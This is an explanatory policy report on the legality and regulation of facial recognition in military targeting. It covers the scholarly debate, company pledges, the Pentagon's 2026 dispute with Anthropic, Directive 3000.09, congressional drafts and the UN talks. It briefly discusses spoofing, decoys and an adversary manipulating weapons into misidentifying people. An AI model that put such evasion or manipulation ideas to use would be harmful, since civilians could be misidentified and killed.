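Rosenzweig and Pacholska find no rule against facial recognition as such. They accept that someone could use it unlawfully, but say this is true of nearly all military equipment. They therefore argue that its legality should depend on its normal or expected use. They also object to treating ethical arguments about human dignity as if they were already law. In their view, the law of war already balances humanity and military need.

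The two scholars also consider whether the right to privacy forbids using facial recognition in targeting. The law of war protects privacy mainly in detention and has no privacy rule for the fighting itself. Human rights law may not apply abroad during active fighting, because the European Court of Human Rights has held that a state does not control an area in such chaos. Where it does apply, it forbids only arbitrary or unlawful intrusions, and the scholars would give verifying the target priority over privacy.

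Identity is usually irrelevant when attacking uniformed troops, but a targeted killing depends on it, so a false match matters. If the software confuses one enemy fighter with another, the attacker has still hit a lawful target and has probably broken no rule. If the person killed was a civilian, the attack appears to breach the rule of distinction, but whether it was unlawful depends on whether the attacker did everything feasible to check.

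Their analysis of drone strikes on a named person assumes that the person is a lawful target, that there is an imminent need to stop him, that the attack will not cause excessive harm to bystanders, and that nothing less than lethal force would work. They call these circumstances ideal. The assumptions isolate the problem of recognition, which makes the legal argument easier to follow, but they set aside most of what went wrong in Kabul. Even perfect recognition would not make a strike lawful if any of these assumptions were false.

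### Unreliable software and old enemies

Rosenzweig and Pacholska warn that using software that is not reliable enough may breach a duty of care. They suggest that an attack caused by a false match would then count as indiscriminate, and therefore as an arbitrary killing under human rights law.

They do not set a minimum accuracy, beyond their flawed comparison with a human accuracy figure of 97.53%. A single minimum would be hard to defend, because software that can confirm a suspect's identity may be far too unreliable for searching a crowd. A weapons review would have to specify the use as well as the error rate, and a commander could not rely on the review for uses beyond the one specified.

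They also worry that the technology will encourage punitive killing, in which a force attacks someone for past acts when he no longer poses a threat. The law of war does not permit that. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a civilian who fights occasionally loses protection only during the act itself and on the way to and from it. Someone with a continuing combat role in an armed group can lose it for as long as he has that role.

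Facial recognition works well with the second category because a force can keep a list of members. It helps little with the first, where only the person's present conduct matters. If a farmer plants a bomb and then goes back to his field, the software will keep matching him for years unless someone removes him from the watchlist. The list of Hamas members who took part in the attack of 7 October 2023 raises the same problem. Some may still be fighters, but taking part in the attack does not by itself make someone a lawful target later.

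### A correct match and a lawful target

Andersin's main reply is that facial recognition can identify a person but cannot determine his legal status. It cannot show whether he is a civilian, or whether he is wounded or surrendering, which would protect him even if he had been a fighter. A correct match could therefore lead to an unlawful killing.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska would probably agree, since they assume from the start that the target is lawful. They and Andersin disagree mainly about whether armies will judge lawfulness carefully. Andersin fears that a high confidence score will anchor commanders, making it harder for them to reject the system's recommendation. Rosenzweig and Pacholska are more hopeful and suggest that future software might recognise the behaviour of someone taking part in hostilities, but they caution that their legal analysis would not automatically apply to such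 software.

### Collecting the faces

The Canadian legal scholar Leah West, whom Rosenzweig and Pacholska quote, suggests comparing a crowd with a database of known combatants and non-combatants to save innocent lives. Because facial recognition requires photographs collected in advance, the system would protect more people only by recording more civilians' faces.

Andersin argues that forcing civilians to have their faces scanned may itself be unlawful. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids coercing protected people, particularly to obtain information. At the Gaza checkpoints, soldiers reportedly used gunfire to move people along. She acknowledges that the argument depends on whether a face scan counts as "information". She also suggests that the convention's requirement to respect people's persons and honour could be a basis for data protection.

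Rosenzweig and Pacholska agree that the main legal risk arises before deployment, when militaries collect and process personal data. But they think the law of war hardly regulates this stage, apart from requiring militaries to review new weapons. In their view, a military could break domestic or human rights law while building its database and still carry out a strike that complied with the law of war.

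### Being right by luck

An attack can also hit the right person without good grounds for believing it was him. In the earlier crowd example, only 8% of matches were correct, so an operator who fired on a match and killed the target would still have acted on evidence that is usually wrong.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies this distinction to autonomous weapons without arguing for or against them. In one example, a soldier decides that a man is a civilian because he is receiving help from Médecins Sans Frontières. The belief is true but unjustified, because the charity also treats fighters.

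Devitt also describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's test for knowledge, under which a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. For a face match, the first condition fails when the software misses the target. The second fails when the software would also have matched whoever else might have been there. A system that rejects nearly all strangers can therefore fail the test if the likely alternative is the target's brother or a decoy.

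Past reliability may not be enough either. Devitt imagines an enemy feeding false data into a normally reliable surveillance system, leading a soldier to believe that civilians are in front of a building. Civilians happen to be there. The soldier's belief is true and seems reasonable, but the data would have been the same if the street had been empty.

She suggests that a drone should sometimes withdraw when it loses part of its evidence. If it normally combines facial recognition with an operator's judgement and other intelligence, recognition alone may not justify an attack after the radio link fails. Her principle favours the abort role because the drone would need positive reasons to continue. She also expects people to demand much greater competence from an autonomous weapon than from a soldier, since one fault could recur in thousands of copies.

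### The Red Cross position

In May 2021, the ICRC called on states to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It cited ethical concerns and the need to protect civilians, as well as fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Rosenzweig and Pacholska's article appeared in the ICRC's journal but does not represent the organisation's position.

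One of the ICRC's concerns is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Using facial recognition to target a particular man addresses part of this concern, because the user has chosen him. But the user still does not know the exact time or surroundings of the strike, and the weapon cannot determine from the man's face whether he has just surrendered.

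The ICRC is asking for new law, so its position is compatible with Rosenzweig and Pacholska's claim that no existing rule forbids facial recognition as such. Its proposed ban would cover their example of a drone that attacks person Y by itself, but not a drone that shows a match to a commander who then decides whether to attack, which is closer to the use they mainly defend.

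## What do defence companies and governments forbid?

Anduril's rule against facial recognition in final-stage targeting is unusual because it singles out the technology. Most published rules on lethal AI limit how much a weapon may do without a person, however it recognises its target. Such a rule restricts a drone that attacks on a face match by itself, but it may allow an operator who has only seconds to decide to act on the same match.

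Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anduril follows its rule. The company has not published the rule, so Luckey and Schimpf could narrow or drop it without announcing the change, and a buyer would have to examine the software to find out.

### What other companies have promised

It is easier to hold a company to a promise it has published, but the company can still withdraw it. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both commitments in February 2025.

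Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, announced in 2019 that it would not put face matching on its cameras, after its ethics board advised against it. That promise was specifically about facial recognition, but it applied to policing. In December 2025, Axon began a trial in Edmonton, Canada, of cameras that compare faces with a police watchlist.

In an October 2022 open letter, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. The letter did not oppose technologies that governments already used for defence. The promise would not clearly cover an unarmed robot that recognises someone for a separate weapon to attack, and it does not bind weapons makers like Anduril.

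Companies closer to the battlefield have mostly described their products instead of promising limits. STM says on its product page that an operator controls the Kargu drone's strike, but this does not commit the company to the same arrangement in later models. Clearview AI's chief executive has advised against relying on a match alone, which is closer to a rule about evidence. That advice would apply at any stage of targeting, but the company cannot easily see what a defence ministry does with a search result.

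### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic faced serious consequences for trying to hold the Pentagon to the company's limits on the use of its AI models. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

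The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure it had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Axios reported that other defence contractors might have to cut ties with Anthropic, and that Microsoft asked for a pause to avoid hampering soldiers. The Pentagon's earlier ultimatum had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which Grantham-Philips (2026) explains in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The 1950 law lets the government make companies put its orders first, but it is much less clear that the government could use it to make a company build a feature it has never sold.

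In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

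Luckey backed the Pentagon and said he would have been more forceful. He argued that the chain of command, not a company, should be responsible for the use of force. But he thought a more tactful negotiator could probably have obtained equivalent limits. OpenAI reached its own deal and says its contract accounts for the same safeguards, which gives his view some support. If that is right, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that insisted on policing them.

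Anthropic's limits would still have allowed most uses of facial recognition in targeting. Its ban on fully autonomous weapons would have covered a drone that attacks on a facial match alone, but not one that waits for an operator's approval, even if that approval is rushed. The other limit applied to surveillance inside the United States, so it would not have stopped an army from collecting images of faces abroad.

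### Can a supplier still refuse?

The appeals court's reasoning concerns what a company can do to a system after delivering it. President Trump had already addressed this in a general policy in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

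Anduril's rule gives it no such power over a customer, because the company has not built the feature and so cannot switch it off. A supplier therefore seems to take less risk by declining to build a feature than by selling it with conditions.

Declining to build is also the weaker limit, because the Pentagon can hire another supplier. The Air Force hired RealNetworks to put facial recognition on small drones, so it did not need Anduril. One company's refusal causes the military some delay and expense, but it prevents a use only if every other capable supplier also refuses or the government adopts the same rule.

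### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It sets conditions for developing and using lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a common belief, the directive does not prohibit the United States from doing either.

None of those conditions mentions faces or biometrics. The central one, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander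 can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to launch. The directive therefore does not guarantee that anyone will look at the target's face before the weapon strikes.

The testing rules would be a bigger obstacle to a face-matching weapon. Developers must show that a system works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For facial recognition, that should mean tests with scarves, masks and decoys, filmed from the angles and distances at which the weapon would operate. NIST's public tests leave out people who try to avoid recognition, so good results there would not be enough. The directive also lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure and requires developers to make any AI in a weapon resilient against spoofing.

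The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, also commit it to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". This bears on facial recognition because its error rates differ between groups of people. Testing for that bias properly would include measuring false matches among the people living where the weapon will be used.

But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and leaves officials to work out the thresholds. Two offices with the same test results could therefore disagree about whether a face-matching weapon was acceptable.

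### When a face match would need senior approval

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops it. A similar group must approve it before troops receive it. Autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals if they are used to defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles, or for non-lethal attacks on equipment, but no exemption covers lethal attacks on people.

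Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval. Whether a face-matching weapon needs it therefore depends on how the weapon is classified. The table applies the directive's definitions to several uses. The answers are interpretations, because the Pentagon has published no ruling on these uses.

| Use of facial recognition | Likely category | Senior approval |
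|---|---|---|
| A drone reports a match and an operator decides to attack | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| An operator has chosen the target, and a mismatch makes the weapon abort | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| An operator names a man, and the drone attacks when it recognises him | Disputable | Depends on the category |
| A drone attacks anyone it matches to a long watchlist | Probably autonomous | Required |
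| An unarmed drone finds a man, and another unit attacks him | The drone is outside the directive | Not required |

The third row shows that the definitions leave a lot open to interpretation. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A commander who names a man and supplies his photograph has arguably selected a target. But the drone still has to identify him among the people below, and if it matches the photograph to the wrong person, it will kill someone no human selected.

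The directive counts a homing missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one the missile will detect. A drone sent to a secluded house where one man lives alone might meet that test. A drone searching a market for him would not, because every face there is a possible target for the software. This matches the earlier contrast between confirming a suspect and searching a crowd. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

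The first row is probably the most important in practice. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator sees a match and has three seconds to act, so the matching software could reach troops without the senior review, though it would still need testing and a legal review. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision and does not require any evidence beyond the match.

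Adding facial recognition to an already approved autonomous weapon may require a new review. The directive requires one if the algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. Moving a face-matching weapon to another continent could also require a review, if officials recognised that its error rate changes with the population.

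### Who can change the directive, and who can check it

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must by law tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, notify Congress of any waiver, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

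These duties keep members of Congress informed, but not necessarily the public. Most checking happens inside the Pentagon, where DOT&E, the weapons-testing office, judges whether major systems have met the standard. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Facial recognition needs expensive tests with many volunteers in many conditions, and an office with less money could easily test it badly.

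### The overdue rewrite

President Trump signed the June memorandum on 5 June 2026 and gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive, so the update was due on 3 September. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued a new version. It may have done so without announcing it, since the law requires it to inform the committees but not the press.

The memorandum is ambiguous about what the update should contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests looser rules if the current reviews count as such barriers. But it also demands AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and it defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Facial recognition would have difficulty meeting that definition because its errors increase so much in poor conditions.

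Some of the new policy will be secret, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, also due within 90 days. A rule on face matches could be in that annex or in the orders for a particular operation, where outsiders could not read it, so the public directive is only partial evidence of what American forces are allowed to do.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk that an enemy might manipulate weapons so that they killed civilians or friendly troops. Gallego (2026) warned that a foreign power could trigger such an incident to make a host country expel US forces. That would be a motive for impersonation rather than evasion, since causing a weapon to misidentify a local official as a wanted man could do more damage than hiding from it. Gallego also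 asked about targeting recommendations from software that is not itself a weapon, and requested answers by 26 June.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building the organisation that would use many of these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. The memo Vincent obtained describes a mission of building unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply. Accurate face matching would be harder with the cheap cameras that cheap drones carry.

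### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. The House and Senate armed services committees included provisions on military AI in their June drafts of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Liang's comparison of the drafts lists no provisions on facial recognition.

| | Senate committee's draft | House committee's draft |
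|---|---|---|
| Method | Puts detailed requirements into law | Orders the Pentagon to revise its directive |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | Leaves more to the Pentagon |
| Control of weapons | Supervision, a way to stop an attack, and a fail-safe for manual control | Covers many of the same issues in less detail |
| Planning software | Includes military AI as well as weapons | Names target development and recommendations to attack |
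| Records | Data and logic behind target selection, and a store of incidents and near misses | Less specific |

The Senate's record-keeping rule could matter most for facial recognition. If the Pentagon had to keep the data behind each target selection, investigators could later find the reference photograph, the match score, the threshold and the frame in which the software made the match. They could then tell whether the software had matched the wrong person or had correctly matched a photograph that was wrongly labelled. The public would benefit only if the Pentagon released the findings.

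Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to a defence bill that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). "Ultimate human responsibility" determines who answers for a strike on the wrong man, but it does not give an operator the time or the evidence to prevent it.

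The House draft applies earlier in the targeting process. It covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would include software that builds target lists from face matches, and probably an unarmed drone that recognises a man for someone else to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation, called the extension a "big change" and said the military had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, welcomed oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

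*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington research organisation, supports a similar change. It argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a face-matching program could need a weapon's tests and reviews even if it ran only on a server.

Critics think the drafts protect civilians too little. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found important gaps in the Senate's efforts, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include robust limits in the final bill. As Liang describes them, neither draft includes the separate Beyer bill's requirement to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. That requirement would come closest to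 a rule on face matches, because a match could no longer be the only evidence for a strike.

The June provisions are not yet law, and will bind the Pentagon only if they survive in a text that both chambers pass and the president signs. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still a committee draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that they still differed. The Senate also wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

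### Britain and Australia

Britain's policy, like the American one, regulates human involvement instead of particular sensors. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance. A drone restricted to one house and one hour might therefore comply even if nobody checked its face match.

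In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described its layers of control, which run from legal review and design through training to the orders for a particular operation. These give officials several chances to notice that a face-matching weapon is unreliable, but they do not forbid one.

Britain and Australia have joined Additional Protocol I, so the treaty itself requires them to review new weapons. States rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders can't check compliance any better there than in the United States.

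### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support a ban. It argued in a 2018 paper that identifying and selecting targets automatically could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Rosenzweig and Pacholska make a similar case for facial recognition.

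The main dispute relevant to facial recognition is whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross wants such a ban. Draft texts that the chair of the talks circulated in 2025 contained no general ban on targeting people. They proposed human judgement and control, with limits on the kinds of target and on the time and place of an attack. A weapon with a single named target, a small search area and a short flight could fit within these limits.

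The talks work by consensus, so any participating state can keep a ban out of the text. The negotiators' mandate ran to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Under the treaty, a new protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states accept it, so any protocol adopted there would not yet bind any government.

In November 2023 the United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which 58 states had endorsed by late November 2024. It has no legal force, so a government that broke it by fielding an unreliable face-matching weapon would face criticism from other endorsing states but no legal penalty.
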